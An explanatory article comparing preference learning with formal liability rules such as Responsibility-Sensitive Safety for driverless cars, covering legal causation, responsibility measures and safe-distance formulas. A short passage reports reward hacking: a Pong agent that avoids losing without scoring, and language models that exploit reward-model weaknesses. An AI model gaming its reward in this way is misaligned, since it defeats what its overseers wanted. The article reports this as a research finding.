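# Specifying agent behaviour by formal liability rules instead of learned moral preferences

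## Two ways to specify how an autonomous agent behaves

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Its designers have to decide beforehand which actions are acceptable, and they can do this in two ways. In preference learning, people compare examples of behaviour, and a training procedure adjusts the agent towards the behaviour they judged better. The other way is to write rules, such as liability rules, which define when the agent is to blame for harm and so limit what it may do. Engineers have developed liability rules furthest for driverless cars, because there is already a large body of traffic law on fault and the most important quantities (distance, speed, braking) can be expressed in formulas.

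No driverless car can obey an instruction never to be in a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) showed this with a scene similar to the following. The ego vehicle, as engineers call the car whose behaviour they are specifying, is in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with a lorry ahead, a van close behind and a car on either side. The paper defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and the boxed-in car has no such action. If it brakes, the van may hit it. If it holds its speed, a car alongside may swerve into it. Designers cannot forbid the car to get into this position either, because any motorway with more than two lanes will produce it, and the ban would in effect stop the car from being driven at all.

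So the designers need a requirement other than "no collisions", and it has to apply to the planning stage. A driverless car works in three stages. Sensing builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras and other instruments. Planning, also called the driving policy, chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or overtaking another car. Acting turns that decision into steering and braking. Preference learning and liability rules are both ways of specifying the planning stage. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car free of both can still crash because its decision logic is bad, and in 2017 they knew of no standard that covered this.

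### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built a training method on this ability, and the basic method is still in use. The agent acts, at first more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. A second program, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that fits the person's choices. The agent then trains to earn high scores, which produces new clips to compare. The agent's training, the person's comparisons and the reward model's learning all run at the same time.

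The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives clips A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Suppose the ego vehicle slows to leave a 50-metre gap behind the lorry in clip A, but follows 15 metres behind it in clip B. The model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73 per cent. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons collected. Christiano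 and colleagues liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 per cent. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method, note that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value. A person who sees two clips of a car driving recklessly will pick the less reckless one, and the model will score it higher, but no score marks the point at which driving becomes acceptable.

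Researchers have applied the method to driving directly, mostly in simulation. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) ask people "do you prefer trajectory A or B?" and choose the questions whose answers would be most informative. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, and they estimate the weights from the answers. An earlier driving study, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), uses seven features, including distance to other cars, speed, position in the lane and a preference for the right-hand lane. In such a sum, more speed can make up for a shorter gap to another car, and no term sets a minimum gap. The researchers in the 2018 study generated their pool of 7,000 questions from 19 "plausible" reward functions, after removing by hand any that would encourage the car to crash, so they had ruled out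 crashing before anyone compared trajectories.

With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to perform nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. In the driving game Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to keep level with other cars, a goal the game does not reward. The agent did so for a substantial part of each run, though changes in the background scenery disrupted this behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, collecting comparisons only at the start of training left the reward model incomplete. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

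Preference learning is now a central method of training language models, and Liu and colleagues describe the same hazard there. A model can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better at what people wanted. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train in one stage, but they still learn from which of two answers a person liked more.

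Claims about driving also need caution, as *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) illustrates. In this study, a simulated car on a crowded highway learned preferences about lane, speed and following distance, but the "human expert" was a program with the correct preferences built in. The experiment measured how well the method recovers a known goal, but did not test whether real people's preferences would lead to careful driving.

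### Writing down what the agent must never do

The other method starts from a rule such as "the ego vehicle never comes closer to the vehicle ahead than the safe distance". A formal specification states such a rule mathematically, precisely enough to prove whether a system satisfies it. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), the proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. On the motorway these would be the ego vehicle's braking logic, a description of how the lorry can move, and the rule about distance. The answer is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails.

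Unlike a reward, such a rule does not rank the behaviours that satisfy it. With enough room behind the lorry, the ego vehicle may stay where it is, drop back or signal for another lane, and all three are equally lawful. The rule also does not constrain how the planner works internally, which is important if the planner contains a neural network. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a specification for a component that distinguishes people from other objects, and they advise specifying the whole car instead. A property like "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to state and does not mention any learned component.

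It is easier to state than to guarantee, though. In the boxed-in scene, the van behind can close up whatever the ego vehicle does, so no planner can keep a minimum distance from every object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets a weaker goal. A car that follows RSS may still be in an accident but should never cause one, though "cause" needs some defining. Mobileye, the driver-assistance company where they worked, published RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the duty in tort law to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. In working out what care requires, the car may rely on reasonable assumptions about other drivers.

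One of those assumptions is that the lorry will brake no harder than a set limit. If the lorry hits a bridge and stops dead, the assumption is false, and the proof that the ego vehicle will not run into it no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a higher limit would cover more of what lorries might do but require the ego vehicle to keep further back. With an infinite limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it stood still, which would be unworkable in traffic.

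Every proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this as an implication: if the mathematical model has the property, and the assumptions hold for the real machine in its real surroundings, then the real machine has the property. Without the second condition, the proof only shows that the model has the property. Formal methods do at least make the assumptions visible. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that researchers write out the model of the environment so that anyone can see what they assumed.

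Papers on software-controlled machines state some kinds of assumption much more often than others. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 such papers, and labelled 53.8 per cent as concerning the mathematical model and only 8.5 per cent as concerning sensing and perception. This is a serious omission for a driverless car, since a rule about distance protects nobody if the car misjudges the distance. Seshia and colleagues want the car to check its assumptions as it drives, but they concede that in rush-hour city traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables the model should include.

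Rules can also conflict with each other. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of traffic law in machine-readable form, gives the example of a car that must cross a lane marking to avoid an obstacle. No one can prove that the car obeys both rules in that situation, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

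### The case against relying on test mileage

Proof is laborious, and a manufacturer has an obvious substitute: drive the car a very long way and count the accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the distances are out of reach, and they begin with a short lemma. Let $p$ be the probability of an accident in one hour of driving, with $p$ below 0.1, and treat the hours as independent. Test the car for $1/p$ hours, long enough to expect one accident on average. The chance of seeing none is

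$$(1 - p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.135,$$

which follows from the inequality $1 - x \ge e^{-2x}$ for small $x$. When $p$ is tiny the true value is closer to $e^{-1}$, about 37 per cent. More than a third of the time, then, a car that does have accidents at this rate will finish the test with a clean record, and the test cannot tell it from a car that never has any.

They estimate that human driving causes one death per million hours, and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. By their lemma, machines would have to drive about three times that distance without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they meet the target.

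The thousandfold target is a choice, inspired by airbags and aviation standards. A softer target would shorten the test, but the test would still be long. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on RAND Corporation research, gives a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the rate assumed in the RSS paper. Showing with the same confidence that a car is no worse than that would take some 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, concludes that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Leaving aside what its crash record shows, that distance is in the range needed for a comparison with human drivers, but it is less than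 one per cent of the 30 billion miles needed for the thousandfold target.

The RSS paper argues that the count of test miles must restart from zero after any change to the planning code, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new way to fail. This is the most disputable step in its argument. A small correction to one function hardly makes every earlier mile worthless, and engineers can argue about what the correction could affect. But they would be reasoning about the code, which is what the paper proposes in place of counting miles.

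Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that simulation does not make counting miles a reliable test of safety either. A simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving policy and fail for the next, if the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and the simulated drivers do not react as real ones would. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that randomly chosen simulated miles are inadequate, however many there are. It proposes systematic coverage, first of road layouts and then of the traffic situations possible on each. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also distrust lists of scenarios, since developers can tune a car to pass the ones on the list.

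This objection applies to any planner whose safety is judged by miles driven, whether or not it was trained by preference learning. A car that follows formal rules still needs testing, because the proof covers its planning but not its sensing. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still rely on data, though they calculate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough with redundant sensors.

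### What the rules leave open

The ego vehicle in the middle lane can now keep a provably safe distance from the lorry, on stated assumptions, but it must still choose how to drive. It could stay boxed in for the next ten miles or drop back to find a gap, and it could brake early and gently or late and hard. The rule permits all of these, though passengers will not like them equally. To choose among them, the designers of RSS use a learned function that estimates the long-run quality of each possible manoeuvre, while RSS restricts which manoeuvres the car may carry out.

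Liability rules might replace learned preferences, or they might only limit a system that has them. To replace them, the rules would have to produce behaviour that people accept when combined with a simple objective, such as arriving on time, without human preference comparisons to fill the gaps. If they cannot, the agent needs another source for the rest of its behaviour, and the rules are useful as an outer limit on it. The answer may differ between domains. On a motorway, much of the harm a car can do depends on distance and speed. For an agent that handles someone's correspondence or money, it is far less clear what should be forbidden or how to write it as a formula.

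## Deciding when the agent counts as the cause of an accident

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the ego vehicle never to be part of the cause of an accident, so a rule-writer must first define "cause". In one ordinary sense, a cause is anything without which the accident would not have happened, and by that definition the goal is as hopeless as avoiding every collision. Suppose the lorry ahead brakes, the ego vehicle brakes behind it, and a van following too closely hits the ego vehicle from behind. The collision would not have happened if the ego vehicle had not braked, so its braking was a cause, but nobody would blame it for that. The rule-writer therefore needs a narrower sense of "cause", as lawyers long have.

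### Causation and fault in the law

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts usually require an action to be both a cause in fact and a proximate cause of the harm. They decide cause in fact with the but-for test: an action passes if the victim would not have suffered the harm without it. The ego vehicle's braking passes, but so do the lorry's braking and everyone's decision to travel that day. The proximate cause requirement excludes some of these causes. It has no precise definition, but courts say that a proximate cause must not be too remote from the harm, or that the harm must have been foreseeable, or that it must not have come about by a freakish route. Someone who acts later can also break the chain between the first act and the harm, but only by acting very culpably, usually with intent and sometimes recklessly, rather than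 just carelessly.

The but-for test can also excuse too many people. If two people each do something that would have been enough on its own to cause the harm, neither act was necessary, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Courts hold both people liable anyway if they were at fault.

Causing harm does not always make someone liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts blasting with driving. People who blast with dynamite are under strict liability, so they must pay for the injuries they cause however careful they were. Drivers are under fault liability, so they pay only if they were negligent, meaning they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Someone who did their best can still be negligent. The entry's current edition recounts the leading case, in which a farmer's hayrick caught fire and the flames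 spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities and still held him liable.

How much care is reasonable? The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave an answer in algebra. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, a tanker's propeller had holed it, and it had sunk with its cargo of flour. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote $P$ for the probability that a barge breaks away, $L$ for the injury if it does, and $B$ for the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting the precaution if

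$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose slowing down past a row of parked cars costs a driver ten cents' worth of time and removes a one in ten million chance of an injury valued at $5 million. The expected cost of the injury is 50 cents, which is more than the cost of slowing down, so a driver who does not slow down is negligent.

Hand's court treated this question separately from causation. The attendant's presence would not have stopped the barge from drifting, so its owner recovered the collision damage in full. But an attendant on board could have called for help from two tugs whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from sinking, alongside the two companies whose employees had checked the mooring lines.

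RSS resembles negligence much more than strict liability. A car that drives as RSS requires is not responsible for a collision, just as a careful driver is not at fault, and the standard is the same for every car whatever its designers intended. RSS does not use Hand's formula, though. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix the assumptions about braking and response times in advance, so any weighing of safety against traffic flow happens then rather than each time the car passes a parked car. This also avoids a problem with Hand's formula, under which the small delays of two hundred drivers might add up to more than one pedestrian's expected injury. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article, proposes comparing burdens and losses person by person instead of adding them up.

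In legal scholarship, "liability rule" has another established meaning. Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) uses the term for a rule that lets anyone destroy another's entitlement by paying a price set by the state. The liability rules discussed here limit what the agent may do, and it cannot gain permission to break them by paying.

### How RSS assigns responsibility

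Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the familiar rule that whoever hits another car from behind is to blame, but they find an exception. Two cars are driving slowly up a hill when the front one slows down, rolls backwards and collides with the car behind. The rule would blame the rear car, but common sense blames the front one.

Under RSS, an agent is responsible for an accident if its conduct did not comply with the proper response, the limits on braking and steering that apply once two road users are dangerously close. The van is responsible because it did not brake at the required minimum rate after its response time. The ego vehicle braked for the lorry no harder than RSS allows, so it is not responsible.

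Unlike the but-for test, this definition does not depend on whether acting differently would have prevented the collision. Suppose the lorry hits a bridge and stops dead, and the ego vehicle brakes more gently than the proper response requires. Even the required braking would not have prevented the collision, so the weak braking did not cause it under the but-for test. The ego vehicle is still responsible under the RSS definition, taken literally, because it broke the rule.

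That may seem harsh, but it lets the planner check its compliance at every moment from positions and speeds, before anything has gone wrong. To apply a but-for test, the planner would have to predict the accident and work out how everyone would have behaved if it had driven differently. The RSS verdict is crude, however, because each agent either complied or did not. If both cars in a collision broke the rules, RSS provides no way to judge whether one contributed more.

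### Causes that come in degrees

Computer scientists have developed definitions that allow for degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* builds on a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would have depended on the event under some contingency, meaning a change to certain other facts. The outcome must also still occur under that contingency as long as the event does, and the cause must include nothing superfluous.

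Their main example is an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so by the but-for test nobody caused the victory. Now imagine that five of the other voters had chosen his opponent. The result would have been 6–5, and the vote of any one remaining supporter would have been decisive. Each of the eleven is therefore a cause. The degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

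where $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed to make the vote decisive. Here $k = 5$, so each voter bears 1/6. In a 6–5 victory no changes are needed and each of the six winning voters bears 1. In a 1001–0 victory each voter bears 1/501.

An insurer could not use these degrees of responsibility directly to divide a bill, because they do not always add up to 1. The eleven degrees of 1/6 add up to nearly 2, and the six degrees of 1 add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same definitions, points out that degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability. Still, the measure seems to capture qualitatively how people allocate responsibility, according to evidence cited in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016).

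Halpern and Pearl's definition can also distinguish an actual cause from a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it if Suzy had not thrown, so Suzy's throw is not a cause under the but-for test. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition it is a cause, because the shattering depends on her throw if Billy does not throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, since one change was needed, and Billy's is 0.

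Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a measure that depends on what the agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which was his expected responsibility when he fired. They add that what an agent should have known may matter more in law than what it did know. This is close to RSS, which lets a car rely on reasonable assumptions about others.

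However, neither measure contains a standard of good driving. The collision with the van depended on the lorry's braking, the ego vehicle's braking and the van's short following distance, so in a simple model all three have responsibility 1. A planner designed to minimise its degree of responsibility would therefore penalise braking behind a lorry as much as tailgating. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternative actions open to an agent, both of which matter for moral judgement.

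### A collision with no clear culprit

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe a case that RSS has trouble with but a causal account handles easily. The ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, both at motorway speed. The car in front hides a third car standing still in the lane, then swerves around it at the last moment. The ego vehicle sees the stationary car for the first time and cannot stop before reaching it. It cannot swerve either, because there is a car beside it, so it hits the stationary car.

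The ego vehicle could have avoided this only by assuming all along that a stationary car might be hidden ahead. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 metres per second squared, it needs $30^2 / (2 \times 10) = 45$ metres to stop, not counting its response time. Ordinary motorway drivers often keep much less than that from the car in front. So RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that had been true, the car in front could have stopped, and so could the ego vehicle behind it.

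The ego vehicle is not responsible because its assumption, though false, was permitted. The car in front broke the rules by getting too close to the stationary car, but it drove away untouched, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is "not clear if we can blame it" for a collision between two other vehicles. They can show that no collision happens if everyone complies with the rules, so someone must have broken them, though not necessarily someone in the crash.

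Under the but-for test, the driver in front clearly helped to cause the accident. Anglo-American law might well hold that driver liable, since the ego vehicle did nothing culpable enough to break the chain of causation. RSS could close this gap by extending responsibility to rule-breakers who were not in the collision, but someone would then have to decide how far back along a line of traffic to go. The gap hardly affects the planner, because the rules still specify what each car must do, but it leaves the injured person with nobody to claim against under the RSS definition.

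### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

A person can avoid blame and still do a great deal of avoidable harm. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, who co-wrote the RSS paper, soon faced this objection. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) reports critics' concern that human judgement has legal, safety and cultural sides, and that RSS seems to deal only with the legal one. He rejects the claim that RSS is meant to make manufacturers immune to liability.

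Shashua's defence rests on the last of the five common-sense rules behind RSS, which obliges a driver to prevent any accident that can be prevented without causing another. The RSS paper makes this part of the proper response. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle must look for a manoeuvre that would avoid a collision if the other car kept drifting, while staying within the limits that protect everyone else. If one exists, the ego vehicle must take it, and is responsible for the collision if it does not. It may cross a solid line to escape. Shashua says the ego vehicle would also be at fault if it hit a car stranded in the junction, even if it had a green light.

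This deals with the crudest version of the objection, in which a car detects a danger and drives on because it has priority. It helps less in cases where a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. In one of the RSS paper's examples, a car approaches on green while a pedestrian waits at a red light. The car may keep to normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while there is still room to stop, but it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late and is hit. Similarly, a car passing parked vehicles may assume that no hidden pedestrian will dash out in front of it. A court using Hand's formula might expect the car to slow down if the delay were trivial and children were likely to be nearby. RSS can also require this, because its assumptions about the speed of hidden road users can vary by location, but someone has to set the stricter assumptions for places such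 as schools.

The fifth rule also does not let the ego vehicle choose the lesser harm. It may not swerve into a parked car to escape a head-on collision with a lorry, because that would be a second accident. Shashua defends the ban by arguing that severity is subjective and that the car might miss something decisive, such as a baby in the back seat of the car it chose to hit. This argument supports caution when the two harms are close, but it is a weak reason to accept a probable death to spare an empty car. He concedes that society could decide otherwise, in which case the model could include what he calls "blame transitivity", which he and his colleagues chose to leave out. Under it, all the resulting accidents would be charged to whoever started the chain of events.

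Shashua challenges critics to find an accident where RSS would assign blame differently from common sense. He says his team found none in a US government typology of six million crashes, grouped into 37 scenarios that cover 99.4 per cent of them. Even if that is right, it shows only that RSS assigns blame correctly, not how many of those crashes a more cautious driver could have prevented.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

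As more machines share roads and factories, accidents to which several of them contributed should become more common. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that existing methods name a single culprit and so misrepresent harm that had several sufficient causes or came from a failure to act. Their system keeps a tamper-evident record of the commands machines send one another and calculates degrees of responsibility. Its error was a third of a standard method's. When software agents cause harm, there may be no single fault, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because the harmful behaviour arises only when the agents interact.

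Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, work through a case that RSS would treat crudely. Two driverless cars approach a snowy junction with no signs or lights. If the first car brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if only some of the cars drive as they did and the others do their best to prevent it:

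| Cars that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

They then use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds across every order in which they could join. If the first car is the first to stop cooperating, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6. If it is the second, it raises it from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average of 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64, and the other car's share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degrees don't add up to a definite quantity. The remaining 0.12 is due to the ice.

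The first car bears more of the blame because it was better able to stop. This is reasonable if the second car was on a slipperier road. But if the second car had worn tyres, its owner's neglect would reduce the owner's share of the blame. The objective standard in negligence exists partly to prevent that kind of excuse.

*CARGO* (2026), a method for training cars to drive cooperatively, also measures responsibility by what an agent could have avoided. An agent is responsible to the extent that its action created more risk than a safer alternative would have. Training uses this measure to correct the driving policy. Like RSS, CARGO brings responsibility into the planner before any accident, but it treats responsibility as a matter of degree.

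Cars and robots can also restrict someone's movements without touching them. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, count the moves open to a person and compare this with how many would be open if others had behaved as expected. In one simulated scene, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. Removing either one leaves the moves blocked, so each scores zero alone, much like a voter in the 11–0 election under the but-for test. Together, they score above zero. If ten moves would have been open without them and eight are open now, the group's score is 2/10.

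The result depends heavily on what counts as expected behaviour. In these simulations, George and colleagues expect everyone to stand still, which works for people on a small grid. On a motorway, a stationary car is a hazard, so the baseline has to describe how a careful driver moves.

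## Turning the duty of care into driving rules

RSS sums up careful driving in five rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first state them in the language of a driving lesson:

1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another one.

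A computer cannot apply these rules as they stand, because it has no measure of recklessness or care. Most of the work in RSS is replacing the everyday words with distances, speeds and times. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model's logic, describes each finished rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car can check the condition at once from present positions and speeds. If it starts the response while the condition still holds, it will avoid a collision, provided the other road users stay within agreed limits. Hasuo compares the five rules to a contract, because each driver must follow them and may plan on the assumption that everyone else will too.

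A driving rule can be safe but useless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of defining "careful" as never affecting anyone else. A car following this rule would change lane only into a gap so large that nobody behind had to adjust their speed. In busy traffic it would wait forever and hold up the cars behind it. The formulas therefore have to let the car impose on other drivers to a reasonable degree.

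### The gap to the vehicle in front

Suppose the ego vehicle is following the lorry, and both are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour. RSS calculates the gap the ego vehicle needs to avoid hitting the lorry from behind, even in the worst case that its assumptions allow. In that case, the lorry brakes as hard as it is expected to, at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, until it stops. Before it responds, for the response time $\rho$, the ego vehicle speeds up at its maximum acceleration, $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the gentlest braking that the rule permits.

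Take a response time of 1 second, acceleration of at most 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and braking of at most 8 m/s² for the lorry. During the response time the ego vehicle covers

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 = 25 + 1 = 26 \text{ metres},$$

where $v_r$ is the speed of the rear vehicle. It is now travelling at 27 metres per second. A vehicle that brakes steadily at rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, so the ego vehicle needs another $27^2/8 = 91.1$ metres, which makes 117.1 in all. The lorry, braking twice as hard from 25 metres per second, stops in $25^2/16 = 39.1$ metres. The ego vehicle stops short of it only if the gap at the start was at least $117.1 - 39.1$, or about 78 metres. In general, with $v_f$ for the speed of the front vehicle,

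$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+ .$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero, as happens when the vehicle in front is much faster.

At this speed, 78 metres is 3.1 seconds of travel. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) says learner drivers are taught to leave two to three seconds, so the formula is slightly stricter. The one-second response time adds 39 metres, half of the gap. The car travels 26 metres before braking starts, and its braking distance grows by 13 metres because it has sped up. Other choices of response time and braking would change the gap considerably. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenes, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and replaces them with a version set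 at the physical limits, because many scenes that break the RSS distance are still survivable.

The derivation compares only the places where the two vehicles stop, although they could touch earlier. Hasuo shows why this is enough as long as the rear vehicle's braking rate in the formula is lower than the front vehicle's. Once the two speeds are equal, the front vehicle is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap must therefore be smallest either at the start or at the end.

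The formula could fail if the rear car braked harder than the front one. A rear car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes without delay at 10 m/s² stops in 45 metres, while a front car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 50. Comparing their stopping points therefore suggests that no gap is needed. But the rear car gains 8.3 metres on the front one before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if the initial gap were smaller than that.

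When the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation is dangerous and the proper response begins. For one second the ego vehicle may drive freely but accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still and too close, it must not set off. The lorry's only duty is to brake no harder than 8 m/s². At a safe distance, both vehicles may accelerate and brake freely within their limits, according to the machine-checked version of these rules in *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023). The braking need not be steady. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's follow-up to the RSS paper, uses a different braking pattern to suit cars with human drivers and derives the safe distance from it.

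The rules don't require the vehicle in front to help, for example by speeding up when someone approaches fast from behind. Such a duty might seem fairer, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected it because it could produce contradictory orders. With the van closing in behind and the lorry braking ahead, the ego vehicle would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Under the actual rule, it works out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest. Treating vehicles in pairs keeps the amount of computation low however many are nearby, and the proof that the rules prevent collisions also depends on being able to do this.

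### Oncoming traffic

The terms "front" and "rear" don't apply when two vehicles are moving towards each other, as in the earlier case of the car that rolled back down a hill. RSS then makes both drivers responsible for slowing down, but requires harder braking from the one going the wrong way along the lane. That driver must brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, while the minimum for the driver going the correct way is the lower rate $a_{\text{min,brake,correct}}$.

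The worst case is that both accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake as gently as they are allowed to. A car that does this from speed $v$, braking at rate $b$, stops after a distance of

$$S(v, b) = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2b}.$$

If the car in the correct direction is travelling at speed $v_1$ and the other at speed $v_2$, the safe distance is the sum of what each needs in order to stop:

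$$d_{\min} = S(v_1,\, a_{\text{min,brake,correct}}) + S(v_2,\, a_{\text{min,brake}}).$$

Suppose a car overtaking on a country road meets the ego vehicle head-on, each at 25 metres per second, and the ego vehicle need only brake at 3 m/s². The ego vehicle needs $26 + 121.5$ metres to stop and the other car needs $26 + 91.1$, so a safe gap is about 265 metres. That is more than three times the following distance at the same speed, because neither car is moving away from the other. Both must keep braking until they have stopped.

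### The gap to the side

RSS first straightens the road mathematically, to separate motion along it from motion across it. It measures how far a car has travelled along the lane and how far the car is from the lane's centre, as a fraction of the lane's width. A car that follows a bend then has no sideways speed, and neither does a car that hugs the edge of a widening lane, even though its distance from the centre in metres is growing.

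The formula for sideways distance follows the same reasoning as the one for oncoming traffic. For the response time both cars accelerate sideways towards each other, at no more than $a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{max,accel}}$. They then brake sideways, by at least $a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{min,brake}}$, until neither is moving across the road. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the sideways speeds of the two cars towards each other, with a minus sign for a car that is moving away. For a car with sideways speed $u$, RSS sets aside a distance of

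$$L(u) = u\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(u + \rho\,a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{min,brake}}},$$

and the safe distance between the two cars is

$$d_{\min} = \mu + \bigl[L(u_1) + L(u_2)\bigr]_+ .$$

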